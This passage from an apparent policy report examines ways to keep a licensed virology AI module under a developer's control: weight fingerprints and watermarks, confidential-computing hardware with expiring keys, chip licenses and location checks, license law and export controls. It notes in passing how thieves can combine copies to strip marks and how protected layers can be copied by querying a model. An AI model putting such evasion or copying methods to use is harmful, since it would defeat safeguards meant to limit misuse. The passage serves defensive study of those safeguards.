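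Marks also have to survive fine-tuning by a thief. After ordinary fine-tuning on instruction data, Nasery and colleagues' model still gave 77% of the secret answers when it started with 1,024 marks, and over 60% when it started with 8,192. That is more than enough to identify the model, because an unrelated model should give the expected answer at most a third of the time and has practically no chance of matching 77% of 1,024 by luck.

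More recent experiments also found that many marks survive changes to the model. The method in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) uses patterns in how a model discusses a chosen subject. It detected the mark in all 57 tests on modified and attacked models, and in none of the three unmarked ones. Separate tests found the mark after fine-tuning on four datasets. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marked models kept their marks after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations, and the marks also survived *quantization*, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct a hidden identity from many answers even if some of them fail.

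Most of these tests checked whether a model belonged to a particular developer, which is easier than working out which of 200 customers leaked it. They also mostly used the ordinary fine-tuning an honest customer might do, whereas a thief who wanted to remove the marks would try harder.

*Watermarks*, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words, are less reliable. They could help if investigators found only a document that the leaked model had written. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested watermarks built into the weights against quantization, deletion of some weights, merging with another model, and fine-tuning. Most survived some of these changes, but none survived them all. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that after a model has been trained to follow instructions, its watermark can remain strong in general text but fade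 in its answers to instructions, which is how a laboratory would mostly use the model.

Thieves can also combine their copies. Two laboratories whose copies carry different marks could ask both models the same question and treat any difference between the answers as a sign of a mark. Nasery and colleagues countered this by giving each mark to a random selection of the copies, so that all the thieves' copies have some marks in common. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and groups of three thieves, they almost always identified at least one thief if each copy had about 500 marks or more. Larger groups are much harder to catch. By their worst-case formula, a group of four requires about 25 times as many marks as a group of three. They did not test thieves who combined copies and fine-tuned the result.

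Experiments with much smaller, non-language models gave similar results. *ZK-Trace* (2026) correctly identified a single leaker in every trial with 10 or 40 copies. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that simple marks could identify one leaker but failed when several leakers combined their copies. Marks designed to resist such groups did better.

Tracing works only if the developer finds the leaked copy. The leaked copy of LLaMA was easy to find on a public forum, and Analytics India Magazine reported that it still contained the leaker's unique identifier. But Meta had apparently done nothing about it several days later, and by then anyone could download the model. If someone quietly passed a virology module to one friend, the developer would probably never find the copy. If it did, the mark would identify the laboratory that had received the module but not necessarily the employee who had taken it.

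Individual marks are also hard to combine with a lock on a published model, because everyone downloads the same file and every laboratory uses the same key. The developer could perhaps leave a few different swaps out of each laboratory's key to mark it, since the model seems to need most of the swaps but perhaps not all of them. El Feghali and colleagues did not test this, and two laboratories could compare keys and fill in the missing swaps. Marks are better suited to a module that the developer sends to each laboratory separately. The marks would have to be in the module's own weights, because a thief with only the module could run it with the unmarked general model that anyone can download.

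## Hardware that keeps a local model under the licensor's control

Encryption stops protecting a module once the laboratory has the key, because a computer's owner can normally read whatever is in its memory. But some processors and AI chips can keep part of their memory secret even from the owner. On this hardware, a laboratory could run the virology module in its own building without being able to read the weights, and the developer could set an end date for its use that the laboratory cannot remove.

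### From encrypted file to running model

The technique, called *confidential computing*, relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected region of the computer that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes one implementation, in which Intel's processor protects a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the real one). Nvidia's AI chips extend this protection to the calculations they do for the virtual machine.

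For the virology module, the process could go like this:

1. The developer encrypts the module and sends the file to the laboratory, which can store and copy it but cannot read it.
2. The laboratory starts the protected region. The processor encrypts the region's memory with keys that the system administrator never has. The hardware also encrypts whatever passes between the processor and the AI chips, or from one AI chip to another.
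3. The processor computes a hash of the software that has loaded in the region and signs it with a key that traces back to Intel. The AI chips sign their own report. Both reports go to the developer, which is the step known as remote attestation. They include a random number that the developer has just sent, so the laboratory cannot reuse an old report.
4. The developer checks the signatures, compares the hash with that of the software it has approved, and confirms that the laboratory's license is still valid. It then sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected region can open.
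5. The region decrypts the weights and runs the model. Staff type questions and read answers, much as they would with a hosted model.
6. When the key expires, the software in the region erases the key and the weights. The laboratory has to go through attestation again to get a new one.

The last step resembles the renewable keys for chip-design software, except that the laboratory can't alter the program that checks the date. The laboratory still controls the server's ordinary clock, so the program needs a time source that the laboratory can't set back, such as signed messages from the developer.

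Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is free of bugs. If a bug let a user make the program write its memory to disk, the weights would leak even though every signature was genuine. The developer therefore has to keep the approved software small and simple, and withdraw approval from old versions when someone finds a bug.

The laboratory also takes a risk by letting a sealed program from another company handle its secret data. Fortanix's *How Enterprises Can Deploy Model Builders' Proprietary AI Model On-Premises* describes a deadlock in which the customer will not send out its data and the developer will not hand over its weights. Confidential computing can help both sides if the laboratory examines the program before installing it and uses attestation to confirm that the version it examined is the one running. The laboratory can also block all the server's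 network traffic except messages to the developer.

### What the protection costs

Protection used to slow models down noticeably, but it slows them only slightly on recent chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the loss shrank when the model handled more requests at once or longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the later H200.

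Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, used a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. They ran each job on it twice, once with the protection on and once with it off.

| Job | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering questions on one chip, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answering questions on four chips (a model with 229 billion weights) | About 1.5% |
| Answering questions on eight chips (the same model) | About 3% |
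| Answering questions with standard software, not adapted | 30–40% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10–13% |

The chips calculate as fast as before, but encrypting messages adds a delay that depends on how many messages the software sends. In a simulated model, the processor gave the AI chip 181 separate instructions at each step, and protection made the step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the instructions, the step took only 4% longer than without protection. Protection slows training more because the chips constantly exchange results with one another.

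A laboratory would therefore lose little speed by running the virology module on protected hardware, but it would need expensive data-centre chips and someone who knew how to configure them. The slowdown would be somewhat greater when fine-tuning the module on the laboratory's own data, which would also have to take place inside the protected region.

### Closed models on customers' premises

Google already sells its closed Gemini models in this form. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google supplies and manages the software, while the customer buys and maintains the hardware, a Dell server with eight H200 chips in the exact configuration Google has certified. A Google technician installs the software on site. The customer's staff use the model over the local network, so their data stays on the premises.

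The customer owns the server that runs Gemini, but it has to stay online so that Google can keep checking it by remote attestation. Google Cloud warns that if this connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the protected virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google could therefore presumably stop the model by ending the connection.

For customers that cannot allow any connection to outside networks, Google offers an *air-gapped* version of Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on hardware that Google supplies (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). Gemini became generally available on it in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*). The US government has authorised the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*).

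Someone has to carry updates to an air-gapped machine by hand. For Google's smaller air-gapped appliance, the administrator gets the files from Google's cloud storage and transfers them to a separate upgrade machine, according to Google Cloud's *Update and patch device*. Administrators who want to change the system's own files must first request special access from Google through a support ticket, according to Google Cloud's *Modify system artifacts*.

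In April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced a disconnected Gemini server that customers can run in their own buildings. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the protections in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The weights exist only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protected region, the server shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back. To load a new version of Gemini, the server connects briefly to Google over a private line. Customers who can't allow this connection get a new server, and Cirrascale wipes the old one.

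VentureBeat adds that even physical possession of the server does not give access to the weights. But researchers have defeated such protections when they had physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD have said they do not promise that their products will stop such attacks. An approved laboratory would have the server in its own building for years. The hardware should stop a careless laboratory or a departing researcher, but a developer shouldn't count on it against a government that is willing to take the machine apart, because the government would need to succeed only once.

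These products can log how people use the model, but the logs are meant for the customer. Google says audit logs let customers monitor all traffic to and from their on-premises AI, and Sambi describes a gateway that records every request for customers who must satisfy auditors. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises a flat license for each server, with use "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". On Cirrascale's server, a user's questions disappear by default when the session ends. Many customers are paying for this privacy, but a developer licensing a virology module would want to see the records.

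OpenAI relied on older security methods when it supplied its o3 model to the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In May 2025, a company representative and armed guards brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory installed them on Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the internet. By August, Venado was on a classified network, where researchers from three weapons laboratories shared it for work such as studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Moving Venado to that network cut off several unclassified projects that had been using it.

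Neither account mentions confidential computing. OpenAI may not have needed it at a place with guards, security clearances and criminal penalties for leaking secrets. An ordinary vaccine laboratory has none of these, so a developer licensing a model to one would have to rely much more on the hardware.

### Protecting only part of a model

Many computers have a protected region in the main processor but not in the AI chip, and the processor alone is too slow to run a large model. Researchers have therefore tried to protect part of a model and run the rest on an ordinary AI chip. Partial protection also appeals to customers who want to fine-tune the unprotected part.

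Early work on small models protected only the last layer, which turns the model's internal signals into an answer. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this fails for large language models, because an attacker can ask the model many questions and use the answers to train a replacement for the protected layer. In an earlier version of the work, *On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path* (2024), a copy made this way scored 73% on reasoning tests, against 74% for the original, but only 40% on knowledge tests, against 53%.

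Huang and colleagues got better results by instead protecting a few of the first layers, which process the question before the rest of the model does. The customer can still fine-tune the later layers. Protecting more layers makes copying harder but leaves the customer less to adapt, so Huang and colleagues propose a way to choose how many to protect.

It is hard to know which parts of a model matter most. *SecureInfer* (2025), which also divides a model between a protected region and an ordinary AI chip, points out that language models store knowledge across many layers. Other schemes disguise the weights before passing them to the unprotected chip, but *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) finds many of these schemes weaker than their designers claimed.

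It would probably be safer to run a modular model entirely inside the region than to put only the virology module there and leave the published general model outside. If a GRAM module were separated this way, the laboratory would see all the numbers that pass between the module and the general model. An approved user could collect millions of these inputs and outputs and train a copy of each block, which is much easier than copying a whole model from its written answers. It would also be safer to run a tiered model entirely inside the region, because its rearranged weights would reveal the key. On recent chips, full protection slows the model by only a few percent, so partial protection makes sense mainly for customers who don't have such chips.

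### Licenses built into the chip

A developer cannot send a new key every half hour to a machine that is never online, but it can issue an *offline license*, which allows a fixed amount or period of use before the hardware needs a new license. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposes a security module on the AI chip that stops the chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its license key. CNAS notes that some commercial products already have this kind of hardware license.

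*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such a chip could count its own use. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero operations. A valid license adds a set number, each operation uses one, and the chip stops when none are left. To make the counter hard to disable, the design spreads many copies of it across the chip and gives each a small but necessary job, such as part of the chip's addition. An attacker would have to disable most of the copies without damaging the calculations they perform.

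A memo on Yoshua Bengio's website (2024) proposes a more flexible control, a separate processor on the chip that checks each job against rules officials can update. The rules could limit the size of a computation or require a license. Under the proposal, bypassing the check, even by sophisticated tampering, must permanently disable the device. This is a much stronger guarantee than makers of protected processors now offer.

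Both are proposals, whereas Nvidia already sells chips with protected regions. Switching off a whole chip is also poorly suited to licensing a single module, because the laboratory may use the chip for other work. A developer could instead put the counter in the software that runs the module inside the protected region. The counter would then depend on the region's security, but it would stop only the virology module.

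### Where a chip is

US lawmakers have focused on where AI chips go. Smuggling is extensive enough to undermine the export controls on these chips, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to detect whether they have been diverted to a banned destination.

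One method estimates a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's signed reply reaches a server in Frankfurt 10 milliseconds after the server sent its signal, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. Using servers in several cities narrows the possible area.

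In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

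The signals are only one option. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. It would let the Commerce Department choose between several mechanisms, including periodic inspections, and give it up to a year after enactment to impose one. Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips around before a scheduled inspection. The objection is sound, but surprise inspections would answer it. Congress is considering the bill as part of the annual defence bill, and negotiators expect the final text in December 2026.

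The act would help officials find chips, but it would not control which models the chips run. Once chips can prove their location, though, a licensor could ask for that proof before sending a key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that honest owners might welcome location reports as an easier way to show that their chips had not reached banned buyers.

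### A 30-day lease on the virology module

Suppose the vaccine laboratory leases the virology module for 30 days at a time. It buys a server that the developer has approved, and the developer records the identity of every chip in it. The general model and the module run together in the protected region.

Before sending each key, the developer can verify four things:

- the chips are genuine and are the ones on its list;
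- their protection is switched on;
- the region is running an approved version of the software;
- the laboratory's license is still valid.

The developer cannot determine the server's location from attestation alone, because the chips would sign the same report in any country. Locating the server requires timed signals or an inspection. If the laboratory has no internet connection, a staff member could carry the attestation report out on a drive and bring the encrypted key back.

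Now suppose that the developer revokes the license just after sending a key. The longest the laboratory can continue is the time for which that key remains valid:

| Terms of the lease | Longest use after revocation |
|---|---|
| The region shuts down after 30 minutes without contact, as Gemini's does | 30 minutes |
| The region needs a new key every day | 24 hours |
| One key lasts 30 days | 30 days |
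| The same, but the laboratory may renew five days early and keep the unused days | 35 days |
| One key allows 720 hours of running time, with no end date | No fixed limit |

The last arrangement is the kind of allowance that the off-switch proposal describes. The 720 hours would last 30 days in continuous use, but 120 days in a laboratory that ran the module for six hours a day. A developer that wants the module to stop by a certain date has to set an expiry date as well as a limit on hours.

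Shorter terms give the developer more control and make the laboratory more dependent on the developer. A network failure could halt an experiment under a 30-minute limit, while a 30-day key would let the laboratory keep working through most interruptions, including a brief trade dispute like the one over chip-design software in 2025. Expiry cuts off access only after the developer learns of a problem and stops renewing, so a laboratory that hid a breach for a year would keep receiving a new key each month.

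The lease would address most of the problems in the running example. The researcher who left with a drive would have only an encrypted file, since the developer would not send a key to an unknown machine. The laboratory could not move the module to a cheaper data centre without asking the developer to approve the new server. When its approval lapsed, the module would stop within 30 days.

The staff member who asks how a virus might escape existing antibodies is a harder case. Hardware can identify a machine, a software version, a date and, with timed signals, a rough location, but it cannot identify the purpose of a request. The developer chooses the software in the region, so it can include a filter that refuses certain requests and that the laboratory cannot remove. The software could also keep an encrypted log that only the developer can read. But the laboratory would lose privacy, and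 the log would contain the question about antibodies without the reason for asking it.

An approved user could also save the module's answers and use them to train another model without accessing the weights. The software could slow this down by limiting the number of answers each day. A limit low enough to prevent copying altogether would probably hinder the vaccine research too.

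## License terms on downloaded weights and whether they can be enforced

Hardware can restrict where a laboratory runs a module and for how long, but it cannot distinguish questions that serve a vaccine from those that serve a weapon. A developer that wants to restrict purpose has to set limits in a license and rely on the law to enforce them. Developers that publish weights already do this, because they have no other control over people who download a model. Users often ignore the terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that no developer had yet sued anyone for damages or an injunction for breaking them. A private license with an approved laboratory should be easier to enforce, particularly if a government backs it.

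### What the licenses ask for

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or passes on the model, agrees to the terms. Users may alter and share the model, but they must include a copy of the agreement and display "Built with Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need a separate license. Meta can end the agreement after any breach, and the user must then delete the model.

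Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which is part of the license agreement, forbids uses including military and nuclear work, espionage, weapons development and anything subject to the US law against biological weapons. Users also promise not to remove safety measures or switch on functions that Meta has disabled.

Some of the bans are *field-of-use* restrictions, which exclude a whole line of work even if it is lawful. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that may not use Llama to help run a city's power grid. Researchers and government agencies can ask for an exception, which Meta considers case by case.

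The table compares Llama's terms with Google's own terms for its Gemma models, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M license, and Oracle's master agreement. The CreativeML license came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and belongs to a family called Responsible AI Licenses. Oracle's agreement is a standard commercial contract for software that businesses install on their own computers.

| | Llama 4 | Gemma | Open RAIL-M | Oracle |
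|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden purposes | A long list, including military and nuclear work | A long list, including malicious and illegal acts | A shorter list, including medical advice | Anything beyond the customer's own business, and weapons of mass destruction |
| Passing copies on | Allowed, with the agreement attached | Allowed, if the next user's terms include the same limits on use | As for Gemma | Not allowed without Oracle's consent |
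| Discovering a breach | An email address for reports | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable | Oracle may audit the customer on 45 days' notice |
| Export rules | Users must obey trade laws | Users must obey applicable laws | Users must not break any law | Users must obey US export law in particular |

Oracle knows its customers and can inspect how they use its programs, whereas Meta acknowledges in its FAQ that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what they get back. Google reserves the right in its *Gemma Terms of Use* to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot do this to a file on somebody else's computer. Meta's clause on trade laws also adds little, since users have to obey those laws anyway and US export rules probably don't cover published weights.

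A ban can also restrict the wrong people. The Open RAIL-M license forbids a hospital from using a model to interpret test results, but it does not mention armies.

Meta has since dropped restrictions on purpose from the license for its newest open model. It launched Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that does not restrict purpose (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). The analyst firm Futurum Group explains in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that commercial customers avoid building products on a license that has conditions. Restrictive terms therefore drive away customers even if nobody enforces them.

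### People who never agreed

A contract binds only the people who made it. American courts make it easy to form one online, usually requiring only that a website display its terms clearly enough for a reasonable user to notice them. But people often upload copies of a model elsewhere without the terms, and Henderson and Lemley found a website that let visitors use Stable Diffusion without showing them any terms. A licensee who shares a model without the agreement has breached it, but the recipient never agreed to its terms.

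*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how often license terms disappear when models shared on Hugging Face are used in code shared on GitHub. The researchers collected records of 1.6 million models and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They then searched GitHub for programs that loaded these models, excluding those that only mentioned one in a comment, and found 136,375 projects using about 7,000 models. They identified the licenses in each project with a scanning tool and compared them with the model's license.

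Jewitt and colleagues counted 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project as license violations. In 85% of these, a model with an AI-specific license, the kind that usually restricts use, had ended up in a project under a permissive license, which asks for little more than credit. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licenses led to a project with a license of the same type, compared with 6.7% for non-commercial licenses and 92% for permissive ones.

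The 35.5% depends heavily on the rules used to judge which licenses are compatible. Under the European Commission's compatibility table, which has no entries for AI-specific terms, only 3.2% of the same links are violations, and under the table from an earlier study, 1.1% are. Jewitt and colleagues had reason to add the missing terms, but their method may overcount. Many programs do not contain a model and only download it from Hugging Face when run, so the user may still see the model's terms there. The study is better evidence that programmers overlook license terms than that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Many of the conflicts are probably due to carelessness, since choosing a different license for the project would have resolved 86.4% of them.

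A virology module sent directly to named laboratories would pass through fewer intermediaries than an openly shared model. But if someone leaked it, the recipients would not have agreed to its license terms, just like people who download a model from GitHub after its license has been removed.

### Does anyone own the weights?

It is unclear whether copyright covers weights. If it does, it would restrict even people who never agreed to the license, because copying a protected work requires the owner's permission or an exception such as fair use.

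Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and a training process sets the weights automatically. The developer chooses the data and the method, but not the individual numbers. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of prompts, which it compares to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

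In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The case does not settle whether model weights qualify, because Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture, so the court did not have to decide how much human involvement would be enough.

The best argument for protecting weights is that they resemble a program's object code, which courts have protected since the 1980s. Machines produce both, hardly anyone can read them, and both exist to make a computer do something. Someone who downloads a model also copies the entire file, while many of the lawsuits that programmers have lost concerned a functional detail such as an interface. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not.

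Their distinction is convincing for a model trained on whatever a company could collect from the internet. It is weaker for a small module if virologists chose each document and wrote many of the examples. Even if copyright covered that collection, the developer would still have to show that the copyright extended to the weights.

A developer could instead rely on its rights in the software that runs the model, but users can easily switch to another program. It could also argue that the weights contain copies of text that it owns. Two courts disagreed on this kind of copying in November 2025. A Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that a model's weights reproduced song lyrics it had memorised, while the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store the pictures used in training. Neither court decided whether a developer owns its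 weights. Few developers would want to argue that weights contain copies, because authors suing them make the same claim.

### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright covers weights, a developer cannot enforce every license term through copyright. Some terms are *conditions* on the permission to copy, so a user who breaks one is copying without permission and infringes the copyright. Others are promises, which lawyers call *covenants*. A user who breaks a covenant still has permission to copy, so they have only breached the contract.

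The leading case on open-source licenses is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that made free software for controlling model trains. Its license let anyone copy the files "provided that" they kept certain notices and described their changes. A company used the files in its own product without doing so. The district court treated the terms as promises and refused an injunction. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, held that the words "provided that" made them conditions, and it sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider the injunction.

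The owner's remedies depend on whether the claim is for breach of contract or copyright infringement. In a contract case, a court normally awards the money the owner lost, which may be almost nothing if the product was free. In a copyright case, the owner can also claim the infringer's profits, ask the court to have copies destroyed, and sue people who never agreed to the license.

Calling a license term a condition does not always make breaking it copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a company sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft for its customers, although the game's terms banned bots. The Ninth Circuit held that the ban was only a contractual promise, because using a bot did not infringe any of the owner's rights under copyright. The court reasoned that software companies could otherwise turn any behaviour they disliked into copyright infringement.

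If the virology license says that the laboratory may copy the module only onto approved servers, a court could treat that term as a condition because it limits copying. A ban on weapons research limits purpose, so it would probably be only a promise. The developer could partly make up for this by ending the license after a breach, since the laboratory would then have no permission to make further copies.

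### When copyright overrides a contract

If nobody owns the weights, the developer still has its contract, but federal copyright law may *preempt* it. Contracts are a matter of state law, and the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Without this rule, a company could use a contract to restrict material that Congress had left free for everyone.

Courts disagree about when copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license on a database that was not protected by copyright. It reasoned that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, which binds the whole world. Several other appeals courts have followed it, but the Second Circuit took a stricter view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions.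 Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of use. It lost because the court treated the claim as one about copying, which copyright law preempts.

California judge William Alsup went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X Corp., which owns the social network X, wanted to stop Bright Data from collecting and selling public posts that X Corp. did not own. Alsup ruled that X Corp. was trying to create a private copyright system. Henderson and Lemley expect this reasoning to defeat many AI licenses, especially terms that forbid using a model's answers to train a competitor.

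They give limits on harmful use a better chance, because a ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code has little to do with copying. The terms that copyright enforces best are therefore the ones that contract law may fail to enforce without it:

| Term in the virology license | If copyright covers the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the module only onto approved servers | Probably a condition, enforceable as infringement | A contract claim, which some courts might override |
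| Do not use the module for weapons research | Probably a promise, enforceable as a contract | A contract claim, which would probably survive |

Henderson and Lemley's argument is strongest against terms that a company imposes on millions of strangers, and much weaker against a private license. Judge Alsup specifically excluded from his reasoning contracts that two sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length, and an agreement between a developer and a vaccine laboratory would be such a contract. A laboratory that had signed it could hardly claim not to know the terms.

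A private license also lets the developer use trade secret law if it keeps the module secret and requires each laboratory to do the same. It could then sue a researcher who took a copy, and a new employer who knew or should have known where the copy came from. This protection ends once the weights are public, and it does not stop anyone from building a similar module independently.

Other laws give developers less protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, so it could apply to someone who broke a module's encryption only if copyright covers the weights. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would not apply to a laboratory that removed a filter from its own copy, because the developer had already given it access to the file.

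### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, that Chinese researchers had ignored Meta's ban on military use. Six researchers from three institutions had described a system called ChatBIT in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a version of Llama with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Researchers at a state-owned aircraft company had also used Llama 2 for work on electronic warfare.

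Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, also doubted that the system was much good, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that most models train on. The comparison is misleading, because the researchers were fine-tuning a finished model, which takes far less data than training one. But Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

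Meta would have gained little by suing. Its license for Llama 4 sends disputes to the courts of California, and a judgment from such a court against a Chinese military institute would have had almost no practical effect. Terminating the license would have meant asking the researchers to delete their copies. Meta therefore could not enforce its ban on military use against the Chinese army, though it could lift the ban for organisations it trusted. Days after the report, it announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security.

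After the first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites hosting the weights. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies spread and people began contesting the requests.

Developers also have a reason not to sue over their license terms. They train their models on material from other people's websites, sometimes in breach of those sites' terms, and winning a case over their own terms would strengthen the site owners' claims against them.

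### When a government stands behind the terms

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should ban harmful uses directly instead of relying on companies' terms. US law already bans the worst uses. Anyone who develops a biological weapon can go to prison for life, so a license clause against it adds little deterrence. A government can help a licensing scheme more by punishing much earlier breaches, such as giving a false reason for wanting the module or moving it without permission.

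California law backs some private license terms. Its AI Transparency Act requires large AI developers to mark what their systems generate, and to make companies that license those systems keep the marking function. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed the function, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A licensee that continues breaks the law as well as the contract. However, the removal is difficult to detect if the licensee runs the system on its own computers.

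Export control covers more of what the developer wants. If the virology module needs an export license, the government becomes involved at several points:

- **Before delivery**, the developer has to tell BIS who will receive the module and why. The laboratory may have to sign an *end-use statement*, which describes what it will do with the module and commits it not to pass it on without permission. A false statement is itself an offence, even if no harm follows.
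- **In the license**, BIS can set conditions, for example on who may use the module and where. Breaking one violates the regulations as well as any contract.
- **After delivery**, the people involved have to keep their records for five years, so investigators can compare what the laboratory said with what it did.
- **If the module moves to another country**, the rules on reexports apply to whoever sends it, whether or not they signed anything, so they reach some of the people a contract misses.

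The penalties are also much heavier. Someone who deliberately breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can impose civil fines without proving intent. In 2025 the maximum was about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. It can also issue a *denial order*, which bars a person or company from taking part in trade in American goods and technology and forbids others to supply them with either.

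A denial order can matter more than the fine. Suppose a laboratory could save $20,000 by moving the module to an unapproved data centre abroad, with a 5% chance of being noticed. If the developer could win $100,000 in court, the expected cost of the breach would be $5,000. With the maximum civil fine of $374,000 instead, it would be about $18,700, still slightly less than the saving. If a denial order also cut the laboratory off from American equipment and software worth $2 million to its work, the expected cost would rise to about $119,000. These amounts are invented, but they show why a small fee or fine does little to deter breaches that are hard to detect.

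A private contract can imitate part of this. The developer and the laboratory can agree in advance on the damages for a breach, so the developer does not have to prove a loss. But American courts do not enforce an agreed sum that amounts to a penalty, and a private company cannot cut the laboratory off from other suppliers.

These public penalties depend on how the government classifies the module. Few would apply to an EAR99 module that went to an ordinary laboratory in a friendly country, apart from the ban on knowingly helping anyone make biological weapons. A developer that wanted the government's help enforcing its license would therefore have a reason to ask for a stricter classification, although this would make its product harder to sell.

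### Whom the penalties deter

Hospitals, universities and established companies have the most to lose. They buy American equipment and have assets that a court can seize, and many employ export compliance staff. They also tend to check on their own staff, as the University of Florida does with users of MCNP.

The threat of penalties does not deter every company. Cadence had lawyers and a great deal to lose, yet its Chinese subsidiary kept supplying a blacklisted military university. The organisation bears the penalties, often years later, while an employee on commission may profit from a breach immediately. A laboratory director who personally signs an end-use statement has more reason to be careful than one whose institution signs a standard form.

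Penalties do much less to deter a foreign military institute, which can count on its own government's protection and may already be unable to buy American technology legally. They also do little to deter someone who posts a stolen module anonymously, or a person planning a biological attack, who already risks life in prison.

Vague license terms may deter honest users most easily. If a license bans "weapons-related" research without defining it, a vaccine laboratory's lawyers may tell staff never to ask how a virus might escape antibodies. A narrower clause would name the experiments that need approval and give the laboratory someone to consult before it starts.

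## How long a restricted module stays scarce

A capability stops being scarce once outsiders can download an equivalent, even if the licensed laboratory follows every term of its license. How long the restriction on the virology module matters therefore depends on other developers, whom the license does not bind. Encryption exporters faced the same problem in the 1990s, and researchers tried to settle it by counting foreign products.

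### Counting foreign encryption products

In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University published one of the fullest counts of foreign encryption products, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*. They found 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than a survey had found in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. At least 167 of the products used strong ciphers. The team drew on earlier surveys by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, and on manufacturers' descriptions. They judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

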